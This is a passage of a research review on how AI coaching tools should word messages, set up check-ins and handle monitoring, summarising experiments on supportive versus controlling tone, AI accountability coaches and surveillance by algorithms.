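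Smit and colleagues suspect that people accepted "must" because the programme came from universities, and people expect experts to give instructions. They also point to a similar experiment by Altendorf and others, on messages about drinking less, in which tone affected neither felt support nor reactance. People might be less willing to accept such wording from a general-purpose chatbot, though none of these studies tested one.

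In *Optimizing Tailored Communications for Health Risk Assessment*, Valle, Queen and colleagues (2018) reworded instructions in health reports as questions. The original reports told people to fit weighing into their daily routine by stepping on the scale every morning. The supportive version asked, "How can you fit weighing into your daily routine?" and then suggested the same morning weigh-in. Among 1,945 American adults, the change had no overall effect on people's confidence, intentions or opinion of the report. Average intentions for exercise, diet and weight were 5.59 with questions and 5.61 with instructions, on a seven-point scale.

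For exercise, however, the supportive wording seemed to raise confidence when the researchers introduced the report as a standard one, and to lower it when they introduced it as tailored to the reader. Perhaps people who expect personal advice don't want to be asked a question. But the researchers tested many combinations, so this result could be due to chance.

Neither study is a very strong test of the theory, because "Step on the scale every morning" isn't harsh and a cheerful "must" about carrot sticks is unlikely to make anyone feel ashamed. Still, product teams make this kind of edit, and the results suggest that replacing every "must" with "could" will achieve little by itself. The information in a message can matter more than its wording. Bradshaw, Ryan, Noetel and colleagues (2021) found that assurances about information safety made people more willing to use a contact-tracing app,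 whether the message around them was supportive or controlling.

St. Germain and colleagues tested a much sharper contrast. They taught 156 students to stack cups into pyramids and take them down as fast as possible. Before the 1st, 11th and 21st of 30 practice attempts, each student heard a recording. In the controlling version, the speaker told students to "do what I tell you to do" and, if they were thinking of doing it differently, "don't". In the supportive version, the speaker offered hints, said that most people feel unsure at first, and told students they could begin when they wished.

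Students who heard the supportive recording felt more autonomous (*d* = 0.27), but they didn't enjoy the task more or feel more capable. The next day they took 9.86 seconds on average, compared with 10.04 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance (*d* = 0.16). The experiment could rule out a learning benefit larger than about *d* = 0.43, but not a smaller one.

An earlier experiment by Hooyman and others found that supportive instructions improved people's aim in modified cricket bowling. But it had only 16 people in each group, and the supportive instructions included an analogy that the other groups never heard, which may explain the improvement. Delrue and colleagues cite a field experiment in which tennis players enjoyed themselves more and persisted longer when they got feedback in a supportive style.

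The number of ingredients may explain some of the disagreement. Su and Reeve's meta-analysis put the effect of supportive instruction at 0.63, more than twice what St. Germain and colleagues found for felt autonomy. Many of the experiments it covered combined four or five of the supportive ingredients, while the cup-stacking script had only three and left out reasons and choices. Those two could plausibly account for much of the effect, since they give a person something she can use, but St. Germain and colleagues offer this as a possibility for future research to test.

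In *Supporting Autonomous Motivation for Physical Activity With Chatbots During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Wlasak, Zwanenburg and Paton (2023) followed 102 people in New Zealand who used a walking-coach chatbot for three weeks. They varied what the chatbot did but not its tone. For example, it automatically took a third of the users through a planning exercise, asked another third whether they wanted to plan, and skipped planning for the rest. Users who could decline felt no more supported than users who couldn't, and their motivation didn't increase any more.

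With about 34 people in each of those groups, the study could have detected only a fairly large difference. Autonomous motivation rose across all the versions combined (*d* = 0.54), and so did walking, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot, so the chatbots may not have caused these increases. People's autonomous motivation at the end was also unrelated to how much they walked in the last week.

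### People who want a tough coach

One objection to supportive wording is that some people ask for pressure. Folk offers a "relentless" setting, presumably because users want it. Many human coaches agree with those users. One coach quoted by Delrue and colleagues says of certain athletes, "If you don't pressure them they will not train hard enough."

Delrue and colleagues tested whether this is true of young judo athletes. They asked 101 athletes in Belgium, with an average age of 13, why they usually put effort into training. A few days later, right after practice, each athlete read two short comics about a coach and two judokas and imagined being one of the judokas. In one comic, the pair struggled with a difficult exercise despite trying hard. In the other, they messed about and disrupted the session. Half the athletes saw a coach who listened, explained and offered choices, and half saw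 one who threatened and shamed.

The controlling coach did worse in both situations, though less so when the judokas had misbehaved. On a five-point scale, athletes expected to be 1.55 points angrier with the controlling coach than with the supportive one when they were trying but struggling, and 0.75 points angrier when they were misbehaving. They expected to be more defiant towards the controlling coach only when they were struggling. People seem to accept a telling-off more readily when they think they deserve it.

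Missing a run is more like struggling in class than disrupting it. The runner has inconvenienced nobody, and she may have missed the run for reasons she couldn't help. But if she promised the coach on Monday that she would go and then watched television instead, she might think a sharp word is fair. An AI coach usually can't tell which happened, which is a good reason to ask before scolding.

In the study, athletes who trained mainly out of guilt or for approval did not respond better to the controlling coach, as they should have if pressure suited people who are already motivated by it. Of 15 tests of whether an athlete's motivation changed the effect of the coach's style, only one was significant, and in that test the controlling style had the worst effect on the most autonomously motivated athletes. However, 101 people is a small sample for finding such differences, and these were children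 predicting how they would feel about a coach in a comic. None of them had asked for a harsh coach, whereas an adult who picks "relentless" from a menu might take the same words as the help she asked for.

Some evidence suggests that preferences matter. Smit and colleagues cite two earlier studies of printed newsletters, one about cancer screening and the other about fruit and vegetables. Supportive newsletters changed behaviour more than directive ones among people with a greater need for autonomy, which the studies judged by whether people preferred supportive communication. It is therefore reasonable to ask users what tone they like, though these findings don't show that people who like harshness do better with it.

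*GymBuddy* (Eska, Hensche and colleagues, 2026) compared supportive and controlling AI fitness coaches built on a language model. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a technology vendor's summary of the study, 14 people tried four coaches. Three each emphasised one of the theory's needs (autonomy, competence or relatedness), and the fourth was controlling. Participants generally preferred the coaches that supported autonomy and competence, and found the one that emphasised relatedness rather weak. They liked the controlling coach least and found it unfriendly, but it still got them to put in more effort.

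The study was very small, with only 14 participants, and its result fits both views anyway. Someone who believes in tough coaching can point to the extra effort. A self-determination theorist would reply that control can be expected to produce compliance, and would ask whether the participants would still be going to the gym in six months with a coach they disliked.

Insults may not make people try harder. For a master's thesis, *The Provocative Coach*, Schuur (2026) had recreational runners do two five-kilometre runs with different audio cues. When a runner slowed down on one run, the app suggested picking up the pace if it felt good. On the other it said, "You're losing it. I did not expect you to fold this early." Only seven of the 16 runners recruited gave usable data. They averaged 312 seconds per kilometre with the supportive cues and 315 with the insults, a difference that could easily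 be due to chance. Some of their comments suggested that they sped up only briefly after an insult. Stress also tended to be higher on the run with insults, though this difference wasn't significant either.

The main arguments for harsh wording are that some people like it and that it may get them to do more that day. A designer who wants to offer it can achieve much of the same effect by being blunt about the plan, as in the message about three missed Tuesdays. How far a language model should go when a user explicitly asks for abuse is a separate design question.

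### How much wording can do alone

On this evidence, changing the wording alone has a small effect on how people feel and no reliable effect on what they intend to do or how well they learn. The clearest differences in feeling were 0.16 for defiance and 0.27 for autonomy, and the milder edits in the health programmes had no overall effect. Rewriting an app's notifications in a kinder tone will probably not make users exercise noticeably more.

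Almost all of these studies, however, measured the effect of a few minutes' reading or listening, while an AI coach that writes four times a week sends about a hundred messages in six months. Legate and colleagues argue, plausibly, that small effects on motivation and defiance can add up over time and across large populations. But such short studies can't show whether a runner's slight resentment at each message would build into hostility, or whether she would stop noticing the tone after two weeks, as people do with a brusque colleague who turns out to be helpful.

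Repetition could also weaken supportive wording. "I know how hard it is to fit a run in" may sound considerate the first time but automated by the tenth. In the study by Wlasak and colleagues, users talked to the chatbot only once a week for three weeks, yet its repetitiveness was one of their main complaints.

Experiments like these also miss the easiest response to a disliked coach, which is to mute or delete it. Study participants usually read the whole message because they agreed to, whereas a real user can mute the app in two seconds. Tone might therefore matter most for whether users are still reading the messages in the third month, which a study can't detect if it measures intentions five minutes after one message.

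For now, supportive wording is a sensible default. It takes little effort, and none of these experiments found it reliably worse overall. But a team with a week to work on messages should probably spend an hour on the wording and the rest on making sure that when the runner replies "leave it out this week", the tool removes the run from her plan.

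## Setting up check-ins that create accountability

Check-ins probably help people reach their goals, which matters because even a considerate one takes up their time. People who track their progress tend to achieve more, and reporting it to someone else seems to add to the benefit. An AI coach can also make people feel accountable, although in a recent trial most of the benefit of feeling accountable had disappeared within two weeks. There is much less evidence on how often a coach should check in or what happens when it stops.

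### Tracking progress and reporting it

*Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016) is a meta-analysis of 138 experiments with 19,951 participants. Each experiment randomly assigned people either to a programme that encouraged them to track their progress, for instance with a diary or a step counter, or to a comparison group. The programmes got people to track far more often (*d* = 1.98) and helped them reach their goals (*d* = 0.40). Statistically, the increase in tracking helped explain the improvement.

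The usual explanation is that people can't correct a gap they haven't noticed. In one experiment that Harkin and colleagues describe, dieters tasted chocolates and either left the wrappers on the table or dropped them into a half-full wastebasket. Those who could see their own wrappers ate fewer chocolates. Our runner may likewise believe she runs "most days" until she counts.

Tracking helped more when people reported the results or made them public, and when they physically recorded them. In some studies people weighed themselves in front of a class, and in others they sent their step counts to the researchers, which is close to what happens in a check-in. Reporting might help because people feel committed or accountable, want to look good, or guess what the researchers hope to see.

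This is the best evidence that accountability works, but it is stronger for tracking than for reporting. The experiments randomly assigned people to track or not, whereas the finding about reporting comes from comparing experiments that may also have differed in other ways.

Tracking can also fail. Patients with heart failure who weighed themselves daily had no better quality of life after a year than patients who received usual care. In another study, people who carried an ultraviolet light meter spent more time in the sun and got more sunburn than people without one. Perhaps they took a low reading to mean they could stay out.

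### An AI coach, a questionnaire and no help

Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, tested whether people can feel accountable to a program. They randomly assigned 517 employed adults, nearly all in Britain or the United States, to set three career goals for the coming month in one of three ways:

- One group typed in their goals with no help.
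- Another group first answered written questions about their career, what energises them, their priorities and what might get in the way. The app kept them on this task for at least 20 minutes.
- The last group discussed similar topics with "Leon", an AI career coach running on Claude Sonnet, for about 22 minutes on average.

Immediately afterwards, everyone rated how accountable they felt, for example whether they expected the goal-setting system to hold them to their goals. They also rated their reasons for each goal. The researchers used these ratings to calculate self-concordance, the fit between a goal and the person's own interests and values. To do this, they added the scores for intrinsic and identified reasons and subtracted those for guilt and outside pressure.

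About two weeks later, participants rated their progress with statements such as "I feel like I am on track with my goal plan". The analysis covers the 323 people who came back and passed the attention checks. The table gives the differences as *d*, and positive numbers favour the AI coach.

| Measure | AI coach against no help | AI coach against questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Progress after two weeks | 0.33 | 0.08 (not significant) |
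| Felt accountability just after setting goals | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Felt accountability after two weeks | 0.29 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Self-concordance just after setting goals | 0.12 at most (not significant) | 0.12 at most (not significant) |

On a seven-point scale, progress averaged 3.45 with the AI coach Leon, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no help. So the coach did better than no help, but written questions did almost as well. Fifty-three people quit the questionnaire during the first session, probably because of the 20-minute minimum. Those who stayed may have been unusually persistent, which may have raised the questionnaire's average slightly.

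The title's claim about accountability rests on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of Leon's effect on progress came through felt accountability. Leon raised felt accountability by 0.509 points compared with the questionnaire. Each extra point of felt accountability went with 0.290 more points of progress, after allowing for group and self-concordance. Multiplying these numbers gives an estimated effect through accountability of about 0.15 points on the seven-point progress scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.31). The estimated effect through self-concordance was practically zero.

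Only the first of those numbers comes from random assignment. The second is a correlation, and conscientious people might both feel more answerable and get more done. Accountability also explained the comparison with the questionnaire, where overall progress barely differed, but it did not explain a significant share of the difference in progress in the comparison with no help. Schimpf and colleagues think several features of the conversation worked together there, which is plausible but makes the paper's title somewhat stronger than its results.

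The trial also measured the effect of expecting a check-in more than the effect of receiving one, because participants rated their accountability before anyone had followed up. Over the next two weeks, the average rating in Leon's group fell by 0.63 points, and its lead over the questionnaire group disappeared. When the researchers asked for comments at the end, 19 per cent of Leon's group wanted reminders or check-ins, as did about 30 per cent of the other two groups. Only 7 per cent of Leon's group complained that Leon was pushy or unrealistic. People may be more enthusiastic about check-ins after one conversation than after fifty.

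### What self-determination theory can and cannot explain

In this trial, Leon didn't improve the fit between people's goals and their values, and people who felt more answerable to the coach made more progress. A simple version of self-determination theory would instead predict that a good coach helps people choose goals that fit their values, and that they then make progress because the goals feel like their own. Feeling answerable to the coach would be a form of pressure, which at best has both benefits and drawbacks. The trial's results count against removing accountability from a coach on principle.

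It doesn't refute the theory, though. Everyone chose their own goals, and the average self-concordance score was already positive, at 1.9 on a scale from −8 to +8. Being answerable for a goal may feel like structure when people chose it themselves, but perhaps not when a manager set it. The trial couldn't test this difference because nobody had an imposed goal.

Two weeks is also too short to show whether people keep going once the support ends, which is the theory's main concern.

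Progress was also self-reported. People who feel accountable have a reason to overstate what they did over the fortnight, especially when they report it in the same app that set up their goals. If they do, felt accountability would correlate with reported progress even if they did nothing extra.

One small correlation does fit the theory. After two weeks, people who felt more accountable gave slightly less autonomous reasons for their goals (a correlation of −0.15). This could have several causes, but a company should look for this kind of change in its own users after six months.

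### Making accountability feel supportive

Some people who can hold us to account are welcome, such as a good physiotherapist, while others make us hide. David Mohr, Pim Cuijpers and Kenneth Lehman tried to explain the difference in *Supportive Accountability* (2011). They wanted to know why people keep using online health programmes longer when a human supporter is involved. They argued that the supporter makes people feel accountable in a way they can accept, and that this depends on the following conditions:

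- **Legitimacy.** The user sees the supporter as trustworthy and as someone who knows the subject.
- **Agreed expectations.** The user helps to decide what she will do, and the expectations are clear. They concern the process, such as doing three sessions a week, more than the result, such as losing five kilos.
- **Benevolence.** The user believes that the supporter is on her side, and she gets something out of the arrangement herself.

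They also expected people with plenty of intrinsic motivation to need less support. The model is a set of hypotheses drawn largely from research on workplaces, motivation and online communication. It fits self-determination theory quite well, because agreed expectations are a form of structure, and a person who trusts the supporter's intentions is less likely to hear a question as an attempt to control her.

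Mohr and his co-authors were writing about human supporters, so each of their conditions needs adapting for a program. An AI coach may know a great deal about running, but it has no natural standing to ask a runner why she stayed at home. She can give it that standing by inviting it to ask, and the coach can lose it by getting basic facts wrong, for example by asking about a run that she moved to Friday at its suggestion.

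Goodwill is harder to establish, because the user can judge it only by what the program does with her answers. If she reports a bad week and the next plan is easier, she has benefited from answering. If the plan stays the same except for an added sentence of encouragement, she may reasonably wonder why she bothers. A company that counts replies as "engagement" also has a reason to ask more often than she needs.

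### When the coach makes the first move

Lee (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Model as an Interactive Sports Coach*, described preparing for a half-marathon with ChatGPT. He was 25, had almost no background in endurance sport, and could initially keep running for about two kilometres, at 7 minutes 54 seconds per kilometre. Nine weeks later he finished the race at about 6 minutes 30 seconds per kilometre. With one runner and no comparison, nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to the program.

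Lee's opening instructions asked the program for a training summary every morning and for motivational feedback if he skipped a session, but it only answered when he wrote to it. He wrote often in good weeks, when he needed little encouragement, but in bad weeks he frequently didn't open the chat, so he got none. A single case is enough to establish this problem because it follows from how the tool works. Lee recommends that the coach start check-ins, with the user's consent, and that the user control their frequency and quiet hours.

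However, starting the conversation isn't enough. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (Silacci, Rapp and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 280 students in Lausanne to exercise alone, with another student or with "Alex", an AI partner built on GPT-4o. Alex looked like a person for some students and like a cyborg for others. Everyone had a target of 70,000 steps a week. Partners could chat and see each other's progress, including a step count for Alex that the language model made up. If a student and Alex hadn't exchanged messages for 24 hours, Alex sent a message at 1 p.m. After three months, the researchers switched off the social features and kept counting steps for another three months.

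Students reported a stronger bond with Alex than with a human partner, roughly 4.0 to 4.5 against 2.5 to 2.7 on a seven-point scale. Some of the human pairs hardly spoke, which may help explain the difference. One student described feeling embarrassed after making an effort and getting curt replies. But students with a human partner felt more strongly that somebody was there, and because Alex doesn't walk, several students paired with it couldn't take its step counts seriously.

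The bond didn't lead to more walking. Students with either version of Alex showed a less favourable change in steps than students who exercised alone, both while Alex was active and afterwards. Silacci and colleagues describe their prediction that partners would increase steps as "partially supported", but the results for the AI partners were in the opposite direction. When the researchers compared average steps within each phase, no partner group differed reliably from the students who exercised alone.

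The final three months are the closest thing in this research to a free-choice measure, because Alex had stopped writing. In those months, students who had exercised alone walked more than before the study began, while those who had been with the human-like Alex walked almost no more than before. This is consistent with Alex having undermined their motivation, but there are other possible explanations. Only 128 of the 280 students supplied step data to the end, and the researchers did not measure how much anyone enjoyed walking.

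Alex also differed from the coach Mohr and his colleagues had in mind. Students hadn't chosen the target, and one with a long commute said it was hard to fit in. Some complained that Alex insisted on a walk when they couldn't take one, or sent reminders at stressful times. So the result is better evidence against daily messages about an assigned target than against check-ins a user helped design.

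### What rules add and what they cost

Every check-in arrangement has rules, even if they only set when the coach will write. Mutter, Liu and colleagues, in *More Direction but Less Freedom?*, measured how rules affect people's experience of a task. They asked 434 adults to write a short story in five minutes. About half could write whatever they liked, while the others had to include an egg and the line "I meant to tell you a few days ago."

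| Average on a seven-point scale | No rules | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of direction | 4.23 | 4.90 |
| Sense of freedom | 5.55 | 4.43 |
| Enjoyment | 4.74 | 4.40 |

The rules gave people a clearer idea of what they were doing but made them feel less free. People who had a clearer idea of the task or felt freer tended to enjoy it more, so the two effects worked against each other, and the overall effect on enjoyment was inconclusive. The same opposing effects appeared in two further experiments. In one of them, people with rules enjoyed the task slightly more on average.

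In a smaller experiment with 121 students, Mutter and colleagues offered some of them the egg and the line as examples they could use or ignore. The examples didn't significantly reduce the students' sense of freedom, but they didn't significantly improve their sense of direction either. A coach who makes everything optional, as in "Run whenever suits you, here are some ideas", may also fail to give the runner direction. A plan probably needs some firm points to be useful. The runner might feel less restricted by points she picked herself, though these experiments tested only rules set by somebody else.

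Asking for too much detail may also have a downside. In an earlier experiment, *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 543 people to one of five chatbots. The simplest gave a short explanation of good goals and a box to fill in. The most elaborate guided people step by step, offered suggestions, and kept asking questions until each goal had a date and a measurable result and each plan had a clear cue for action.

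People who used the elaborate chatbot wrote much better goals and plans than people who used the form. On 4-point scales, they scored 3.62 against 2.15 for how specific their goals were, and 3.24 against 0.85 for the quality of their plans. But they were less inclined to carry out those plans, with an average intention score of 5.22 against 5.87, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

Perhaps the questioning made the goal feel less like their own. It might also have made them realise how much work the goal would take, which would make the lower figure more realistic. The researchers offer both explanations but didn't follow up to see who made progress. Commitment doesn't have to fall, because Leon's users also ended up with more specific goals and were no less committed than the other groups. One possible reason is that Leon let people change the subject. Leon was meant to be a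 career coach, but 40 per cent of the goals set with it were about something else, such as fitness or money, compared with 11 to 13 per cent in the other groups.

The coach should ask about the goal before the details, and then ask about it again afterward. Once the runner has worked out that five runs means going out in the dark on two evenings, the coach can say, "Now that you can see the whole week, is five still the number you want?" The coach should treat a lower number, such as four, as a successful outcome.

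### Four decisions

**Who starts the contact.** Lee's experience is a good reason for the coach to write first, at times the user has agreed to. The user should also be able to start a conversation at any time, because a tool that only sends scheduled questions can't help someone who gets a sore knee between check-ins.

None of these studies compared check-in frequencies, so a designer has to rely on indirect evidence. Felt accountability had faded two weeks after a single conversation, which suggests that monthly check-ins would be too rare for most people. Alex's daily messages irritated some students. For a plan of five runs a week, one weekly check-in is a sensible start. Someone trying to write every day might prefer a nightly question, as in Folk's example.

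Timing within the week matters too. A question on Sunday evening is good for planning the next week, but it comes too late to change this week's runs. A short message on Thursday, when three of the five runs are still ahead, lets her decide how to fit them in.

A check-in should ask what the user did before asking what it achieved. According to a summary of the Harkin review in REF 2021, Britain's national assessment of university research, tracking mainly changes whatever is tracked, whether that is a behaviour or an outcome. A runner who wants to go out more often should therefore report her runs rather than her weight, which depends on many other things.

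A check-in can also prompt the user to plan what to do next. Mehjabin, Kautz and Nepal (2026), in *Not All Nudges Land*, analysed 369 journal entries by 20 students who used an AI journaling app. When the app's prompt named a behaviour and invited a plan, about half of the entries contained an intention to change something. With open-ended prompts for reflection, only 9 per cent did.

However, entries with an intention were no more likely to precede an improvement over the next three days. Among entries with an intention, those that preceded an improvement were longer, with a median of 45 words against about 26. The study was small and exploratory, and people may write more when they already mean to act. The results support asking for a plan as an easy thing to try, but a coach shouldn't treat "I'll go tomorrow" as a sign that the problem is solved.

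**How to skip or stop.** Felt accountability is the sense that one may have to explain oneself, so a coach that accepts every silence without comment may not create much of it. But if the coach keeps asking, some of the people it asks will be ill, grieving or finished with running. A user who goes silent may need help or may want to be left alone, and the program usually can't tell which.

The user is the best person to decide how many times the coach should try to reach her on a bad day, and it's best to decide beforehand, on a good day. By default, the coach should try a small number of times and then stop. Ending the check-ins altogether should be as easy as starting them, and she shouldn't have to delete the app or lose her plan to do so.

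### A sample check-in agreement

Suppose our runner has decided that she does want to try for five runs a week. The coach could propose the following and let her edit any line before she accepts it:

> You'd like to run five times a week, and you usually manage three now. You've asked me to check in so that a bad week doesn't turn into a bad month. I'll write every Sunday at 7 p.m. to ask which runs happened and what you'd like to change next week. A one-line answer is fine. On Thursdays at noon I'll send a short note about the runs that are left, which you don't need to answer. If the plan isn't working, we'll change it. You can move, shorten or drop a run, or choose a different number. You can answer "skip" to any question, and I won't ask why. If I don't hear from you on Sunday, I'll try once more on Tuesday. After three Sundays without an answer, I'll ask whether you want to continue,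 and if you don't reply to that, I'll stop writing until you do. I'm a program, so you won't be letting anyone down by missing a run or a message. I'll use your answers to adjust your plan, and I won't send them to anyone else. We'll try this for six weeks, and then I'll stop unless you tell me you'd like to go on. You can write "stop" to end it sooner.

The agreement has firm terms, such as Sunday at seven, but she can change any of them. The questions are about runs, which she can control, and the coach commits to using her answers. The promise not to send her answers to anyone else has to be true, and any data the tool collects without asking her needs a separate agreement. The numbers (one reminder, three Sundays, six weeks) are guesses that a company should test.

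It is worth telling her that she won't be letting anyone down, even though this might weaken the feeling that makes check-ins work. Leon's users knew they were talking to an AI and still felt accountable. A coach that depends on her imagining a disappointed friend is also using the friendly guilt that good wording avoids.

Some users will want a stricter coach. The runner could add a line saying that changes to the plan take effect only the next morning, so she can't cancel a run the same day. "Stop" would still work immediately, and the rule should never apply to illness or injury. As with Overlord's fines, she may come to resent a rule she wrote herself, so the coach should ask her about it after a week or two.

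The agreement ends after six weeks unless she chooses to renew it, whereas most subscriptions continue until the user cancels. If she lets it lapse but keeps logging her runs, she can see a month later how many she does unprompted. If the number hasn't fallen, she may not need the check-ins any more. If it has dropped to two, she can start them again, perhaps with a different question or a smaller goal.

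## Choosing what is monitored, by whom and for what purpose

A watch that counts a runner's steps can show the count only to her, or send it to an AI coach, her sister, her employer or her health insurer. Self-determination theory predicts that whether she feels helped or controlled will depend on who gets the count and what they intend to do with it. Laboratory experiments mostly support this prediction, but studies of real workplaces support it much less clearly.

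### Recording, being observed and being judged

Product makers often use the word "tracking" for three arrangements. A user may record her own behaviour, for example by writing each run on a calendar. A system may observe her automatically, as when her watch logs her sleep. Someone with power over her may judge her, as when an employer uses her step count to decide a bonus or a stickK referee decides whether she loses her money. The evidence that tracking helps people reach their goals comes from programmes that encouraged them to follow their own progress, so it doesn't necessarily apply to an employer's dashboard.

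Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, give the example of a smartwatch that fails to count a bike ride. If the wearer is tracking a goal of her own, the mistake hardly matters, because she knows she cycled. If her insurance discount depends on the watch's data, she may be unable to correct the error. She might then start walking to places she would rather cycle to, because the watch counts walking.

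An AI coach is harder to classify because it observes the runner and comments on what it observes, but can't dismiss her or raise her premium. A comment like "You only managed three" can feel like a verdict even when it has no consequences. The arrangement can also change quickly, since a user can set up a single Overlord rule that gives her co-founder something to judge her by every night.

Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, classify workplace monitoring by its purpose, invasiveness, timing (continuous or occasional) and transparency (how much people know about it). They treat data on thoughts, feelings and physiology as the most invasive, followed by data on a person's body or location, and then data on task performance. By that ranking, a call centre that counts calls is less invasive than a coach that records a runner's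 heart rate all night and asks about her mood in the morning. She presumably accepts this because she chose the coach and expects to benefit, but she may stop accepting it if the data goes to someone else.

### Cameras and mirrors

The classic experiments on surveillance used the same logic as the puzzle experiments on rewards. In *Turning play into work*, Lepper and Greene (1975) gave 80 children aged four and five an unfamiliar activity, one child at a time. They told some of the children that a television camera would monitor how they did. They also told some that they could win a chance to play with very attractive toys, while the others didn't know about any reward beforehand. The camera and the reward varied independently, so the researchers could measure the effect of each.

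The camera reduced the children's intrinsic motivation. According to Deci and Ryan, later researchers found the same result with a video camera and college students, and with an observer in the room. The camera in these studies came with no prizes or penalties. Deci and Ryan explain the result by saying that people so often use surveillance to control one another that we tend to take it as control even when nothing depends on it. They also report that people who expected someone to evaluate their work made less creative collages, and that surveillance had a similar effect.

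In the study with college students, *Intrinsic motivation and the effects of self‐consciousness, self‐awareness, and ego‐involvement*, Plant and Ryan (1985) found that a mirror lowered intrinsic motivation, as a camera did, although nobody was on the other side of the mirror. Making students feel that their self-worth was at stake also lowered it. Students who generally worried more about how they looked to others tended to have lower intrinsic motivation, but a tendency to pay attention to one's own thoughts and feelings was unrelated to it.

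Thinking about oneself seems harmless in itself, but it may become harmful when a person looks at herself as a critical observer would. If that is right, a private graph of weekly runs could affect a runner who wants to work out why Tuesdays go badly quite differently from one who wants to find out whether she is lazy. Keeping the graph private would protect both runners from other people's judgment, but the second would still be judging herself.

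Enzle and Anderson (1993) found that surveillance lowered people's intrinsic motivation when the observer intended to control them, but not when the intention was benign. This result matters most for designers because it suggests that observation can be harmless if people trust the reason for it.

The people in all these experiments were doing short tasks and hadn't asked to be observed. A runner who buys a watch and switches on the tracking has chosen to be tracked, and she may see the sensor as hers. The experiments are more relevant to a school or an employer that hands out trackers.

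### When the monitor is an AI

Schlund and Zitek tested whether people mind monitoring by an AI more than monitoring by a person. They first asked 107 Americans who had experienced both to describe one occasion of each. People remembered feeling less autonomous under the AI (*d* = −0.32) and having a stronger urge to criticise, avoid or "game" it. But the two occasions could differ in many other ways. For example, someone might be comparing exam software that flagged her for looking away with a manager she liked.

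The next two studies therefore gave students the same task and changed only the monitor:

1. Students met in groups on Zoom and thought up themes for a theme park. The researchers told them that either a research assistant or an AI would follow their work in real time and evaluate it.
2. After three minutes, the monitor told them that they weren't coming up with enough ideas and should try to think of more.
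3. Each student then worked alone for five minutes and listed as many attractions as possible for one part of the park.

The "AI" was only a Zoom account with the name "AI Technology Feed", so the students were reacting to what they believed about it.

In the first of these experiments, with 157 students, those monitored by AI came up with 6.07 ideas on average, compared with 8.37 for those monitored by a person. When asked for feedback on the study, about 31 per cent of the AI-monitored students criticised the monitoring, compared with 7 per cent of the human-monitored students. However, the human monitor, a research assistant, had come into the room and spoken, while the AI had stayed throughout and sent a written message. So Schlund and Zitek repeated the experiment with 117 students. This time both monitors appeared as a name without video, stayed for the whole task and sent written messages.

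| Study 3 | AI monitor | Human monitor | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt autonomy (seven-point scale) | 3.91 | 4.61 | −0.70 |
| Ideas in five minutes | 6.18 | 7.74 | −0.43 |
| Students who criticised the monitoring | 11.7% | 0% | |

The data don't suggest that students with the AI monitor came up with fewer ideas because they felt controlled. Students who felt less autonomous were more likely to criticise the monitoring, but they came up with about as many ideas as the others. The difference was 1.56 ideas, of which an estimated 0.04 came through autonomy. Schlund and Zitek suggest that the AI may have made people uneasy or made it harder to concentrate.

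People may also simply try harder to impress a person. Every student in the experiments had a monitor of some kind, so the results can't show whether the AI lowered performance, the human raised it, or both. A company choosing between an AI coach and no coach would need a comparison with an unmonitored group.

The monitor also told everyone that they had too few ideas, whatever they had written. One student complained that the AI "wasn't that accurate, I was trying to write a lot of things". The results are a fair warning about a coach that criticises people on thin evidence, such as one that scolds a runner for a missed run when her watch had a flat battery, but they are less relevant to a coach that gets its facts right.

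### Does a helpful purpose make a difference?

In Study 4, Schlund and Zitek asked 814 Americans to imagine selling products by telephone. Each person read that an algorithm or a human would analyse a sample of their calls, either to evaluate their performance or to give them feedback for their development.

| Average on a seven-point scale | AI, to evaluate | Human, to evaluate | AI, to develop | Human, to develop |
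|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt autonomy | 2.49 | 2.85 | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Intention to quit | 5.20 | 4.92 | 4.34 | 4.55 |

When the purpose was evaluation, people expected to feel less autonomous with the AI than with the human (*d* = −0.30). When the purpose was development, they expected to feel slightly more autonomous with the AI, but the difference was not significant. Intention to quit followed the same pattern, though the difference between AI and human evaluation was only marginally significant.

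Changing the purpose of monitoring raised felt autonomy by 0.69 points when an AI did the monitoring, but by only 0.18 when a human did. Schlund and Zitek had expected something like this, because a person who reviews your calls to help you may still form a low opinion of you, whereas people may think that a program won't. They cite earlier work by Raveendhran and Fast in which people felt more autonomous when feedback on their tracked behaviour came from an algorithm rather than a human. This could be an advantage for AI coaches, since a runner, for example, may find it easier to tell a program than a person that she skipped a run.

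Still, even the best of the four averages was 3.18, below the middle of the scale. A friendly purpose made the monitoring less unpleasant, but people still expected to feel rather controlled. They were also imagining a job from a description they had read for a minute, whereas real employees know how colleagues with poor figures have been treated. Schlund and Zitek warn of a backlash if an organisation describes monitoring as developmental and then uses it to evaluate people. They also ran their studies before the release of ChatGPT, and people who now talk to a language model every day may feel differently about being monitored by one.

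### What happens in real workplaces

Employers have monitored staff electronically for decades, so workplaces are the largest source of evidence on the effects of monitoring. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples from laboratory and field studies. The table shows correlations with monitoring. A correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.2 when the two groups are the same size.

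| Studies included | Job satisfaction | Stress | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.10 | 0.11 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Monitoring with performance targets | −0.25 | 0.04 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Monitoring without targets | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Monitoring with feedback | −0.31 | 0.27 | 0.05 (not significant) |
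| Monitoring without feedback | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.02 (not significant) |

On average, monitored employees were slightly less satisfied and slightly more stressed, and they performed no better. Monitoring also correlated weakly with counterproductive behaviour, such as slacking or wasting the company's resources (0.09). Employees may do this out of resentment, or companies may monitor more closely where people already slack. Monitoring correlated with stress in field studies (0.16) but not in laboratory studies (0.00), so short experiments may miss some of the harm.

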